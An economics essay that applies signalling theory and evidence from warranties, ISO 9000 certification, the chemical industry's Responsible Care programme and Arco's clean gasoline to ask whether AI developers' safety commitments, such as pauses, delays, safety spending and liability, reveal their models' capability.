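| Threshold | Chance that strong and weak developers reach it | Expected cost of signing for each | Belief if it is reached | Belief if it is not |
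|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, with a wide buffer | 80% and 20% | 16 and 4 | 80% | 20% |
| As in the example | 50% and 5% | 10 and 1 | 91% | 34% |
| High | 10% and 0.1% | 2 and 0.02 | 99% | 47% |

Developers rarely reach a high threshold, but when one does, outsiders get nearly conclusive evidence about its capability. The rest of the time they learn almost nothing. Lowering the threshold gives them evidence more often, but that evidence is weaker.

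This assumes that outsiders can see whether a developer has reached the threshold, but usually they see only what it declares. A cautious developer may declare a threshold reached because it can't rule it out. If 30% of weak developers make a declaration, most of them as a precaution, and strong developers still declare only when they reach the threshold, outsiders' belief that a declaring developer is strong is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. Strong developers may also keep quiet to avoid the pause. If half of those that reached the threshold kept quiet, only 25% of strong developers would declare, against 30% of weak ones, and a declaration would lower the belief from 50% to 45%.

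A weak developer has no reason to declare falsely that it has reached the threshold if it would lose 20 from the resulting pause and gain at most 10 from the reputation. But most frameworks require a pause only if the safeguards aren't ready. A developer that already has them can make the declaration, lose little, and still look highly capable. A declaration followed by a long, visible pause is therefore much better evidence of capability than one followed by a launch.

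### Escape clauses

Developers can also make a commitment conditional on their rivals' progress. The Carnegie primer suggests that early commitments include a clause releasing a developer if a rival that has made no such commitment is close to building a more capable model.

Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that pledge. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that pauses no longer apply if the company believes it does not lead its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made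 no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The earlier promise was also less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. If a developer has an even chance of revising its promise before it binds, the expected costs in the example fall to 5 for the strong developer and 0.5 for the weak one, which is still a tenfold difference.

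A clause that releases developers without a lead favours weak developers even more. Suppose a strong developer is in the lead in 80% of the cases in which it reaches the threshold, and a weak one in 10%. Signing then costs the strong developer 8 and the weak one 0.1. However, pausing under such a clause reveals more than pausing without one, because the developer must have reached the threshold and also think that it leads. Outsiders who started at even odds should then be about 99% sure that it is strong. A developer that reaches the threshold and carries on implies that it does not think it is ahead, which may cause problems if it has told investors that it is.

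### Money for safety research

A developer that spends $100 million on safety research has $100 million less for other things, however capable its models are. Spending can therefore distinguish strong developers from weak ones only if strong developers can get money more easily or get more safety per dollar.

Suppose that each unit of spending costs a strong developer 1 but a weak one 2, because the weak one has to raise money on worse terms. If a reputation for strength is worth 10, spending between 5 and 10 separates them. Now suppose that 30% of weak developers have a rich parent company, which lowers their cost to 1 as well. If half of all developers are strong and the usual spending is 5, all the strong developers and the rich weak ones spend that amount, so outsiders who see the spending should be only 77% sure that a developer is strong.

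The same problem arises with charitable gifts. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, note that economists have explained gifts of money as a way of showing wealth, but that this cannot explain volunteering, because giving time suggests that one's time is not worth much. Developers can likewise commit either money or staff time to safety. According to UA.News, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and related work during its delay and was moving more than 100 other employees. A developer gives up less by such a move if its capability research is going badly than if it is going well, so outsiders who do not know how the research is going cannot tell how much it has given up.

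Safety skill can make a promise informative about capability if the developer promises a result rather than a budget. Suppose meeting a safety standard costs a skilled developer 3 and an unskilled one 12. If 70% of strong developers and 30% of weak ones are skilled, and only skilled developers promise to meet the standard, outsiders should be 70% sure that a developer who promises is strong and 30% sure that one who doesn't is strong. That difference is worth 4 in reputation, so only skilled developers are willing to promise.

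Announcing a research project is also easier than getting results from it. Anthropic publishes goals for its safety work, and in April 2026 it reported that it had met one of them by launching its planned "moonshot R&D projects". Starting a project shows that a developer had the money and the will. Findings that outsiders can check are better evidence of its skill, and they may also be some evidence of its models' capability if the research could only have been done on very capable models.

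### Liability for failures

A developer could promise to pay for the damage its models cause, as a manufacturer does with a warranty. Suppose it promises to pay 200 if its model fails seriously within a year. A developer with a reliable model puts the chance of such a failure at 2%, so its expected cost is 4. A developer with an unreliable model puts the chance at 10%, so its expected cost is 20. If a reputation for reliability is worth 10, only the reliable developer makes the promise.

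The promise works as a signal only if the developer can pay. An unreliable developer with assets of 30 would go bankrupt after paying 30 of the 200 it owed, so its expected cost is 10% of 30, or 3, which is less than the reliable developer's 4. The promise would be a stronger signal if the developer had to deposit the money in advance or persuade an insurer to cover it.

Reliability is also only one part of capability. In Taboga's formula, a 1% chance of going wrong at each step becomes a 63% chance of failure over 100 steps. A model with a 0.1% chance at each step reaches the same 63% over 1,000 steps. Customers tend to give harder work to better models, so a developer whose model is ten times as reliable may have no fewer failed tasks to pay for. A promise to pay for each failed task would then cost both developers the same, unless it limited the length of the tasks.

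Liability for misuse may even cost a strong developer more than a weak one, because a model that can help with a serious cyberattack exposes its developer to claims that a weaker model never would. A strong developer might therefore refuse such liability for the same reason it might refuse to sign a conditional pause.

### Weak developers with good intentions

Many developers make commitments to show something other than capability. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, argues that developers urgently need credible ways to show that their work is benign, meaning that it poses no significant danger to third parties. This is hard partly because the most convincing evidence may give away trade secrets or weaken security. A developer could prove that its work is benign without revealing how capable it is.

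Conscientious developers make the two-month delay weaker evidence of strength. Suppose half of all developers are strong, and 40% of both the strong and the weak are conscientious. Conscientious developers place a value of 8 on preventing the harm that the delay might prevent, and the others place no value on it. All the strong developers delay. Most weak developers do not, because the delay would cost them 12, but the conscientious weak ones do, because they gain 8 from the harm prevented as well as the improved reputation. Out of 100 developers, 50 strong and 20 weak ones delay, so outsiders should be 71% sure that a developer that delays is strong, whereas they could be certain if no developers were conscientious.

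In this example, a safety commitment is the best evidence of capability when outsiders already know that the developer is not conscientious about safety. A two-month delay then proves that the developer is strong, because its weak counterparts would not wait. Outsiders learn nothing about capability from the same delay by a developer they know to be conscientious, since its weak counterparts would wait too.

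Delaying a weak model usually prevents less harm, so a conscientious weak developer has less reason to wait, which helps outsiders tell it from a strong one. If it values preventing that harm at only 1, it gains at most 11 by delaying but loses 12, so it releases its model. But developers do not know exactly how dangerous their models are, and the conscientious ones may well assume the worst.

### Why higher stakes can hide capability

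Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study signals that depend on two hidden traits. One trait, the natural action, is what someone would do if nobody drew conclusions from it. The other, gaming ability, is how easily they can go beyond that action. Frankel and Kartik find that as the incentive to impress increases, the signal reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

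In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), the same two economists work with a simple formula:

x = η + mβγ

When the commitment is a delay, x is the number of months a developer waits, η is how long it would wait if nobody were watching, and γ is its gaming ability. β measures how much better outsiders treat a developer for each extra month, and m measures the stakes. If all developers had the same gaming ability, outsiders could subtract its effect from x and find η exactly. When gaming ability varies, they cannot tell a developer that would have waited anyway from one that is waiting longer to be treated better.

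Suppose the two traits vary equally and are unrelated. Outsiders who compete with each other, as investors do, will give each extra month of delay as much weight as the evidence justifies. In Frankel and Kartik's example, where m is 1, that weight is 0.68, and the observed delay accounts for 68% of the variation in natural delays and 32% of the variation in gaming ability. By the same formula, the shares are 50% and 50% if m is 2, and 20% and 80% if m is 10.

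For AI developers, the effect of higher stakes depends on whether capability is part of the natural action or part of gaming ability. A developer with a very dangerous model may want to test for a long time even if no one is watching, which makes capability part of the natural action. Higher stakes then make capability harder to infer from a delay. But a developer with a long lead loses less than its rivals by adding months of testing for show. This makes capability part of gaming ability, so higher stakes make it easier to infer. An outsider who does not know which effect is stronger cannot tell whether a boom in AI investment has made delays more or less informative about capability.

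How informative a delay is also depends on whether the two traits are correlated. If higher stakes and outsiders' responses make gaming ability count as much as the natural action (mβ = 1), the delay accounts for 50% of the variation in natural delays when the traits are uncorrelated, 75% when their correlation is 0.5, and 25% when it is −0.5. Frankel and Kartik expect a positive correlation in school tests, because richer families tend to provide both good preparation and help with test-taking. They think a negative one is plausible among online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. Developers' delays will be relatively informative if those with long leads also have the most dangerous models, and much less informative if those best at publicity have few other strengths.

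Frankel and Kartik also find that showing an act to more observers can leave the existing ones less informed. A developer that reports a delay privately to a regulator is trying to impress only the regulator. If it also announces the delay to investors and recruits, it has more to gain from prolonging the delay, and the regulator may learn less about how long the developer thought the model needed.

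### When commitments are rewarded

In a related result, Bénabou and Tirole find that a contribution to a public cause reveals less about a person's concern for the cause when the material reward for contributing is larger. In their model, a person may contribute out of concern, for the reward, or for the sake of reputation, and an observer sees only the combined effect of these motives. If people differ as much in their desire for money as in their concern, and the two are unrelated, the observer should attribute all of an unusually large contribution to concern when there is no reward, half of it when the reward is 1, and a fifth when the reward is 2.

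Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson in which researchers invited people to join a blood-donor programme. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered about $7, and 53% agreed when they could give the money to charity. Bénabou and Tirole interpret this as people avoiding an act that the payment had made look less generous. Among men, 28% agreed without payment and 37% agreed with it, so the effect is not universal.

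A safety commitment may bring many rewards, and outsiders rarely know what they are worth. UA.News reports that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, less than two weeks before it announced the six-week delay. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that the company has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. All of this could be true, and an investor who saw only the delay could also explain it by a wish to please new shareholders and recruits.

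Making commitments more visible does not solve the problem. Bénabou and Tirole find that publicity generally encourages good deeds but also makes observers suspect that people do them for show. This suspicion matters most when people differ greatly in how much they care about their image. A famous commitment may therefore be less informative than an obscure one of the same size.

Outsiders can reduce the distortion by responding less to the signal. In Frankel and Kartik's example, an observer who could commit to a policy in advance would give the signal a weight of 0.59 instead of 0.68. People would then exaggerate less, and the signal would account for 74% of the variation in natural actions instead of 68%. A regulator could adopt and announce such a policy. Competing investors probably could not stick to one, because once a developer had announced its delay, each would do better by giving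 it the full weight the evidence justified.

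## Do warranties and certificates reveal quality in ordinary markets?

Like AI developers, sellers of cars and washing machines know more about their products than outsiders do, and they make promises to reassure people. Their promises are easier to study than AI developers' commitments because outsiders can see whether the products break down and compare the result with the promise.

### Why a good product should carry a good warranty

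Suppose one seller's washing machines break down 10% of the time and another's 40%, but buyers cannot tell them apart. A warranty pays the buyer a fixed sum after a breakdown. Raising that sum by 10 costs the reliable seller an average of 1 per machine and the unreliable seller 4. The single-crossing condition therefore holds, and a large enough warranty should identify the reliable seller. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes Michael Spence's 1977 model of a market with many sellers, in which better firms offer larger warranties. Buyers who know how warranties and quality are related can infer quality from the warranty.

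Grossman reaches a different conclusion about a single seller whom buyers have never dealt with. His buyers dislike risk, so they most value a full warranty, which covers their entire loss from a breakdown (80 in the example). A buyer with this warranty ends up with 100 whether or not the machine works, so he will pay 100 without needing to know how reliable the machine is. After paying for breakdowns, the reliable seller keeps 92 and the unreliable one 68.

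Suppose the unreliable seller offers a warranty of only 30, at a price of 85. It would keep 73, 5 more than before. The reliable seller would keep 82 from the same offer, 10 less than before. Only a seller whose machines break down more than 30% of the time gains from the change. Even with the smaller warranty, such a machine is worth less than 85 to the buyer, so the buyer should refuse. The same reasoning applies to any other partial warranty, because any gain to the seller is a loss to the buyer. Every seller therefore offers the full warranty.

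Buyers in this market are well protected, but the warranty does not help them tell reliable sellers from unreliable ones, because both offer the same one. Buyers would learn about a seller's reliability only if it offered a weaker warranty. They can ignore quality because the seller covers their whole loss, but no AI developer could fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

Grossman applies similar reasoning to facts that a seller can prove. He imagines someone selling a box that holds up to 100 apples, who may stay silent about the number inside but may not lie about it. Buyers should assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said so. They should also take a label promising at least six apples to mean exactly six, because a seller with more would have promised more. Because buyers treat silence as a sign of poor quality, every seller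 who can prove quality does so, a result economists call unravelling. Grossman warns that this result fails when disclosure is costly. Letting outsiders examine an unreleased model might give away a developer's trade secrets, so a refusal is only weak evidence that the model is poor.

He was also surprised that sellers do not use warranties more. He observed that people can buy insurance against theft, but not from the company that sells the burglar alarm.

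### When the buyer is careless

One reason may be that a warranty changes how buyers behave. Lutz (1989), in *Warranties as Signals under Consumer Moral Hazard*, studies a seller much like Grossman's, except that breakdowns also depend on how carefully the buyer uses the product. In the model, neither the seller nor any third party can observe this care, so the warranty cannot require it.

In the washing-machine example, suppose the breakdown rates of 10% and 40% apply only if buyers look after their machines, and rise to 50% and 60% if they don't. Under a full warranty, buyers have no financial reason to be careful, so another 10 of cover costs the reliable seller 5 and the unreliable one 6. The unreliable seller's cost is then only a fifth higher than the reliable seller's, whereas with careful buyers it would be four times as high.

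Lutz shows that the usual relationship between warranties and quality can reverse. In her model, the better product can have a low warranty and a low price in a separating equilibrium. A buyer who assumed that a larger warranty meant a better product would then choose the worse one.

In *Warranties, Durability, and Maintenance*, Lutz and Dybvig look for the warranty that best balances the incentives of producer and buyer. More cover gives the producer more reason to make a durable product but gives the buyer less reason to maintain it. Their solution is a warranty that pays well for an initial period and nothing afterwards.

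Similarly, a customer who knows that an AI developer will pay for a model's mistakes has less reason to check the model's work. The developer's expected cost then depends partly on how careful its customers are, so its willingness to accept liability is weaker evidence that its model is reliable.

A newcomer may also need a warranty more than an established company does. *Warranty Signalling and Reputation* models a new product competing with one whose reliability buyers know better, and finds that the less reliable of the two may carry the longer warranty. Likewise, an AI developer with a long record of good models may have little need to reassure outsiders. If less established developers make more safety commitments for this reason, an outsider who ignored their records could easily mistake those commitments for a sign of greater technical capability.

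### Tests of the theory

Wiener (1985), in *Are Warranties Accurate Signals of Product Reliability?*, compared warranties with reliability ratings from *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products. He found that the two were related for several classes of consumer goods, as did Kelly (1988). Similar studies by Bryant and Gerner and by Priest, published between 1978 and 1981, did not support the idea that warranties accurately signal reliability.

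These results don't settle whether sellers use warranties as signals. If Grossman is right, all sellers offer the same warranty, so warranties don't correlate with quality. If Lutz is right, the correlation may be negative. A positive correlation can also arise because a manufacturer is catering to different customers, rather than signaling. In *Warranties, Extended Warranties, Product Quality*, a manufacturer sells high quality with a full warranty to buyers who highly value a working product, and low quality with a partial warranty to the rest.

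If products with longer warranties are more reliable, a buyer can use warranty length to choose between products, whatever the sellers' reasons for offering the warranties. But this helps him only if it adds to what he already knows, and someone who has read the magazine's ratings may learn little more from the warranty.

In *An empirical test of warranty theories*, Chu and Chintagunta (2011) tested rival explanations of why warranties exist, using data from the American markets for computer servers, which businesses buy, and cars, which mostly go to households. They found evidence for two explanations, insurance (buyers pay to avoid risk) and sorting (sellers offer different terms to buyers with different needs). Their earlier study, *Quantifying the Economic Value of Warranties in the U.S. Server Market* (2009), treated insurance and price discrimination as the two main reasons for server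 warranties. Sellers would have both reasons even if buyers knew exactly how good every product was. Likewise, a developer may accept liability for its model's failures simply because a customer such as a bank will pay extra for the protection.

Buyers may also misinterpret warranties. *A Consumer-Side Experimental Examination of Signaling Theory* (Boulding and Kirmani, 1993) sets out conditions under which a higher warranty raises, lowers or does not change buyers' opinion of a product. *Contractual structures and consumer misperceptions* (Michel) shows how a company can profit from buyers who underestimate the trouble of making a claim. If only a quarter of the customers to whom the unreliable seller owes 80 ever claim it, the seller's expected cost per machine falls from 32 to 8, the same as that of a reliable seller whose customers all claim. Buyers who expected everyone to claim would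 think only a reliable seller could afford such a warranty, and would overrate the machine.

### Advertising and introductory prices

A seller can also signal quality by spending money that it will recover only if customers come back. The economist Phillip Nelson proposed this explanation of advertising in 1974. Suppose an item costs 6 to make and sells for 10, and customers buy it four more times if they like it but never again if they don't. Each new customer is worth 20 to the seller of a good product but only 4 to the seller of a bad one. If buyers try only heavily advertised products, spending between 4 and 20 on advertising per new customer is profitable only for the seller of the good product. The advertisement does not have to contain any information, as long as people can see that it was expensive.

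An introductory offer can do the same. If the first item is free, both sellers lose 6 on it. The good seller makes 16 on later sales, so it gains 10 overall, while the bad seller never recovers its 6. Milgrom and Roberts developed the theory in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (1986), in which a seller can combine price and advertising to signal quality at the lowest cost.

A safety delay could work like an expensive advertisement. The developer publicly gives up revenue and recovers it only if customers who later try the model keep using it. But a developer that never releases the model has no later sales to make up for the lost revenue. The delay would also have to attract the customers, and a free trial gives them a more direct reason to try the model and lets them judge it for themselves.

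### ISO 9000 certificates

ISO 9000 is a family of international standards for quality management. To get a certificate, a company documents how it controls quality and passes an outside audit. The audit covers its procedures and does not guarantee its products. A well-run factory should need fewer changes to pass than a badly run one, so the certificate should be easier for better suppliers to get, as education is for abler applicants in Spence's job-market model.

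In *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), Terlaak and King used an eleven-year panel of American manufacturing plants to test whether ISO 9000 certification works as a signal. They found that plants grew faster after certification and that operational improvements did not account for the extra growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more difficulty getting information about suppliers.

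The effect was larger where buyers had less information, as we would expect if the certificate were a signal, since a buyer who already knows a supplier well has little use for its certificate. However, the growth is evidence of what buyers believed, and they may have been wrong. Some may have required the certificate from all their suppliers without drawing any conclusion from it, although that would not obviously explain why the effect varied with information. Business customers that order the same parts every month would probably have noticed if certified suppliers were no better than others, which gives some reason to think the certificate was informative.

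An AI developer could get a similar certificate for its safety procedures. This might be good evidence that the developer is well organised, but a well-organised developer can have a mediocre model. The certificate would reveal capability only if developers with better models could get it more easily, and there is no particular reason to expect that from an audit of procedures.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

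The American chemical industry started the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The main trade association required all members to adopt the programme, which had six codes covering more than 100 management practices.

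These codes required members to work at reducing their waste, but each member chose its own target. Members assessed their own progress every year and reported it to the association, which had not expelled anyone for falling short. A regulator can measure whether a company has cut its pollution well below the legal limit, but Responsible Care did not require its members to reach any particular level.

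King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They took each plant's toxic emissions from federally required reports, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and line of business. In 1990, firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, as were larger firms, firms with better-known names and firms in more polluting sectors. So if an outsider already knew a firm's size, sector and public profile, learning that it was a member should have made them think it more likely to be a heavy polluter.

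King and Lenox had predicted this, because firms with poor records have more to gain from looking like everyone else. A common standard can act as what they call a "smoke screen", hiding the differences outsiders would otherwise use to tell firms apart. But they found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left. The programme came with membership of an existing association, so its poor performers may mostly have been members already. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison.

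Members did not improve faster than non-members either. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test is limited because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and after 1990 improvement sped up among non-members but not among members.

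Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on a whole industry. AI developers are in a similar position, since a disaster at one could bring regulation for all. Careful developers therefore have a reason to want careless ones in a common programme, where they might improve. But admitting careless developers reduces what outsiders can learn from membership.

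King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a programme run by the American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees credited the nuclear programme with reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than Responsible Care and the backing of a government regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King adds that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

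Responsible Care later moved towards outside checks. An industry representative told the *Duke Chronicle*, a student newspaper, that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme was mandatory, with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Basta, writing for the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, later described compliance and auditing as mandatory. The results for 1987 to 1996 therefore apply to Responsible Care without outside checks and may not apply to the later version.

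### Which conditions does an AI safety commitment meet?

Outsiders learn the most about quality from a promise when they can see failures, the maker has to pay for them, and the promise is harder for poor performers to make. The table applies these conditions to the promises discussed so far.

| Promise | Can outsiders see a failure? | Does the maker pay? | Is it harder for poor performers? |
|---|---|---|---|
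| Product warranty | Yes, the product breaks down | Yes, if buyers claim | Usually, unless careless buyers even out the breakdowns |
| ISO 9000 certificate | Partly, through audits | It can lose the certificate | Yes, if the audit is strict |
| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | Partly, through emissions reports | Rarely, as nobody was expelled | No |
| Delay of an AI model | Yes, if it gave a release date | Mostly in reputation | Only if waiting costs them more |
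| Promise to pause at a danger threshold | Seldom, as the developer runs the tests | Mostly in reputation | No, they are less likely to have to pause |
| Liability for an AI model's failures | Often, if someone can trace the harm | Yes, if it has set money aside | Yes for reliability, not for misuse |

A delay that meets the first two conditions is weaker evidence of quality than a warranty that meets them, because a warranty costs the seller more if the product is bad. A developer that promises to wait three months and does so has shown that it keeps its promises, but it could have kept this promise with a model of any quality. A fine for early release would make the promise more credible, but not better evidence of capability.

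A promise to pause at a danger threshold looks more like the early Responsible Care programme. The developer largely assesses itself, and it can change the policy before the promise binds, as Anthropic did when it dropped its earlier pledge to pause. Outside evaluators such as METR can make failures easier to see, but they lack the power to punish a developer, which King and Lenox thought outsiders might need.

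Liability backed by a deposit comes closest to a warranty, but serious AI failures are much rarer than broken washing machines. A magazine that followed 100 machines from each seller would expect about 10 breakdowns from one and 40 from the other, but an AI developer may have only one leading model. At the earlier failure rates of 2% a year for a reliable developer and 10% for an unreliable one, most developers of either kind would have no serious failure in a given year. If outsiders start with even odds, a year without a failure should raise their belief that the developer is reliable only to 52%. The deposit can still distinguish reliable developers from unreliable ones in advance, but only if each developer can estimate its own chance of failure fairly accurately, and with failures this rare it has little experience on which to base an estimate.

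## Can a firm show a regulator that safety is affordable by exceeding the rules?

A regulator considering a tighter safety rule needs to know how much it would cost. Regulated firms usually know, but most of them don't want the rule, so the regulator has good reason to doubt them when they say they can't afford it. A firm gives the regulator better evidence if it already meets the tighter standard voluntarily, which economists call overcompliance.

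A firm might exceed the rules because it wants the regulator to tighten them for everyone. If its competitors would find the tighter standard harder to meet, the firm can gain even though its own costs rise. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, works out when such a firm can persuade a government to regulate.

### Two firms and an uncertain government

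In the model, two firms sell the same product. They can make it with a dirty technology, which harms the public, or with a clean one, which doesn't. The clean technology costs firm 1 an extra θ per unit and firm 2 an extra θ + c. Everyone knows c, which is firm 1's advantage. Both firms also know whether θ is low or high, but the government does not. The moves are as follows:

1. Chance makes θ low or high, and both firms find out which.
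2. Firm 1 chooses a technology. Firm 2 uses the dirty one, because it has nothing to gain from a stricter rule.
3. The firms compete and earn their first profits. The government sees which technology firm 1 uses but does not see prices or quantities.
4. The government decides whether to require the clean technology.
5. The firms compete again. If there is no rule, both use the dirty technology because it is cheaper.

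Denicolò makes three assumptions. First, firm 1 gains from regulation whether θ is low or high, so its statements about the cost would not be credible on their own. Second, regulation benefits society if θ is low and harms it if θ is high, so the government wants to know which it is. Third, the government initially thinks a high θ is likely enough that it would not regulate without further evidence.

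In his main example, the extra cost θ is either 0 or 1/8, and firm 1's advantage c is 1/4. The product sells for 1/3 when both firms use the dirty technology. The firms compete by choosing how much to produce (Cournot competition). The table follows from his formulas, with profits rescaled so that each firm earns 100 when both use the dirty technology.

| | Clean technology is cheap (θ = 0) | Clean technology is costly (θ = 1/8) |
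|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's profit if both are dirty | 100 | 100 |
| Firm 1's profit if only it is clean | 100 | 56 |
| Firm 1's profit if both must be clean | 156 | 127 |
| Firm 2's profit if both must be clean | 25 | 14 |

Going clean early costs firm 1 nothing if the technology is cheap and 44 if it is costly. This difference satisfies the single-crossing condition, so going clean can be a signal. Firm 1's gain from sending it is

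Φ = zδ × (profit if both must be clean − profit if both are dirty) − (profit if both are dirty − profit if only firm 1 is clean)

Here z is the probability that the government regulates after seeing firm 1 go clean, and δ is the weight of later profits relative to first-period profits. This weight can be greater than 1 because the second period may last much longer than the first.

### Three cases

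Suppose the government is certain to regulate if firm 1 goes clean. If δ is 1, firm 1 gains 56 by going clean when the technology is cheap but loses 17 when it is costly. It therefore goes clean only when the technology is cheap, and the government is right to regulate. This separating equilibrium exists for any δ between 0 and 1.65. At 1.65, the later gain of 27 from regulation, multiplied by δ, just offsets the first-period loss of 44 from going clean when the technology is costly.

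When δ is above 1.65, firm 1 wants the government to regulate even if the clean technology is costly, and it is willing to pay for the signal. Suppose δ is 3, the government initially thinks the clean technology is 20% likely to be cheap, and the dirty technology does enough harm that regulation raises welfare by 41 if the clean technology is cheap and lowers it by 41 if it is costly. The government then regulates only if it thinks the clean technology is at least 50% likely to be cheap. In the semi-separating equilibrium, firm 1 always adopts the clean technology if it is cheap and does so a quarter of the time if it is costly.

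In 100 such industries, all 20 leading firms with a cheap technology go clean, as do 20 of the 80 with a costly one. The government sees 40 clean firms, knows that half of them have a costly technology, and regulates 55% of their industries. The resulting 22 rules benefit society in 11 industries and harm it in the other 11. On average, welfare after the government's decision is no higher than if it had ignored the signal.

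Denicolò calls the behaviour of the 20 firms with a costly technology "over-overcompliance", because they exceed the rules even though a tighter rule would do more harm than good. (There is also a pooling equilibrium above 1.65, in which the government treats going clean as a sign of high costs and nobody does it. Denicolò finds it less reasonable.)

If δ is low enough, firm 1 doesn't go clean even when the clean technology is cheap. That can't happen in the example above, where going clean costs nothing if the technology is cheap. It can happen in his second example, where firm 1 has the market to itself until a newcomer enters. The newcomer can afford to enter only if it is allowed to use the dirty technology. The clean technology costs an extra 1/8 or 1/4, and firm 1 has no other advantage.

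On the same scale, firm 1 earns 225 as the only firm in the market with the dirty technology, 172 as the only firm with the cheaper version of the clean technology, and 100 if it has to share the market. Using the clean technology costs it 53 now and gains it 72 later, so it does so only if δ is above 0.73. Below that, the government never learns that the rule would be affordable. With the costlier version, firm 1 uses the clean technology only if δ is above 3.71.

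In these examples, the government learns something about θ, the cost of the technology, but nothing about c, firm 1's advantage, which it knew from the start. A regulator that sees a firm exceed the rules may therefore be right that the rules are too lax, but it would be wrong to conclude that the firm is further ahead of its competitors than the regulator had thought.

### Other reasons to exceed the rules

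Denicolò compares his theory with two older ones. One is that a firm may exceed the rules to please customers who care about the environment. The other is that it may do so to pre-empt regulation, by persuading the government that no new rule is needed or that a milder one would be enough.

| | Signalling low costs | Pre-empting regulation | Pleasing customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to notice? | The regulator | The regulator | Customers |
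| What does the firm hope will happen to the rules? | They become stricter | They stay as they are or change as little as possible | It need not care |
| Do competitors want the same rules as the firm? | No, they would lose from stricter ones | Usually | Not necessarily |

A firm that exceeds the rules was not necessarily signalling just because the rules later became stricter. It may have tried to pre-empt regulation and failed, or the rules might have become even stricter without its efforts. Better evidence would be that the firm lobbied for the stricter rules while its competitors lobbied against them. Denicolò gives the oil company Arco and the chemical company DuPont as examples.

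### Arco's gasoline

Arco announced a cleaner gasoline called EC-1 in August 1989, alongside officials from the California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), Arco sold it to dealers at the same price as the leaded gasoline it replaced, although it cost more to make. About a year later, Arco did the same with a premium gasoline that cost an extra 4 cents a gallon to make. Arco's chairman, Lodwrick Cook, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Arco Delivers Its 2nd Punch in Cleaner-Burning Gas War* that the company "wanted to convince regulators and legislators" that such gasoline was the most efficient way to clean up the air. He also hoped to recover the 4 cents by winning market share, so Arco was trying to attract customers as well as persuade regulators.

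In July 1991 Arco presented a third, much cleaner gasoline, EC-X. The Los Angeles Times' *Arco Ties ‘Clean’ Gasoline to New State Standards* (1991) reports that EC-X would cost about 16 cents a gallon more than ordinary gasoline, and that Arco would not sell it unless the state required every oil company to make the same type of fuel. Cook argued that no company could afford to sell it while competitors could undercut that company with dirtier gasoline. Arco also offered the formula free to any refiner.

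The regulator adopted its new standards that November and put their cost at 12 to 17 cents a gallon (California Air Resources Board, 1991), close to Arco's figure for EC-X. Unocal's *Respondent's Proposed Findings of Fact* (2004), a competing refiner's legal brief, describes EC-X as the foundation of the standards and says it met all of them except the one for oxygen. The head of Arco's refining business told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that most other oil companies were "sticking pins in our doll". Texaco's president complained in the Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Hits California Reformulation Move* that the new fuel would cost about 20 cents more and bring little benefit.

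Arco therefore wanted the stricter rule and its competitors did not, as the signalling theory predicts. But Arco also had a financial reason to want it. The Los Angeles Times (1991) observed that each refiner's cost would depend on whose formula the state chose, and that Arco's formula would presumably require the fewest changes at Arco. Brown (2009), in *The Market Effects of Going Green*, found that the rules raised wholesale gasoline prices in California relative to other regions, probably because of higher production costs. Denicolò cites an earlier paper by Brown, which found that the industry became more concentrated, as a sign that Arco may have gained.

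However, EC-X doesn't fit the model well. Firm 1 proves that the clean technology is cheap by using it at its own expense, but Arco refused to sell EC-X until everyone else had to. Arco had paid to develop and test the fuel, but it would have spent that money even if production had turned out to cost 30 cents a gallon, so the spending wasn't evidence that production was cheap. The two earlier gasolines are better examples of overcompliance, but they cost only 4 cents extra or less, so they were weak evidence that refiners could afford a rule costing 16 cents. The free formula may have been more persuasive, since it let others check Arco's claims.

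The regulator may also have learned less from Arco than it seemed. A spokesman said the regulator had similar data from other companies, which had asked it to keep the data confidential.

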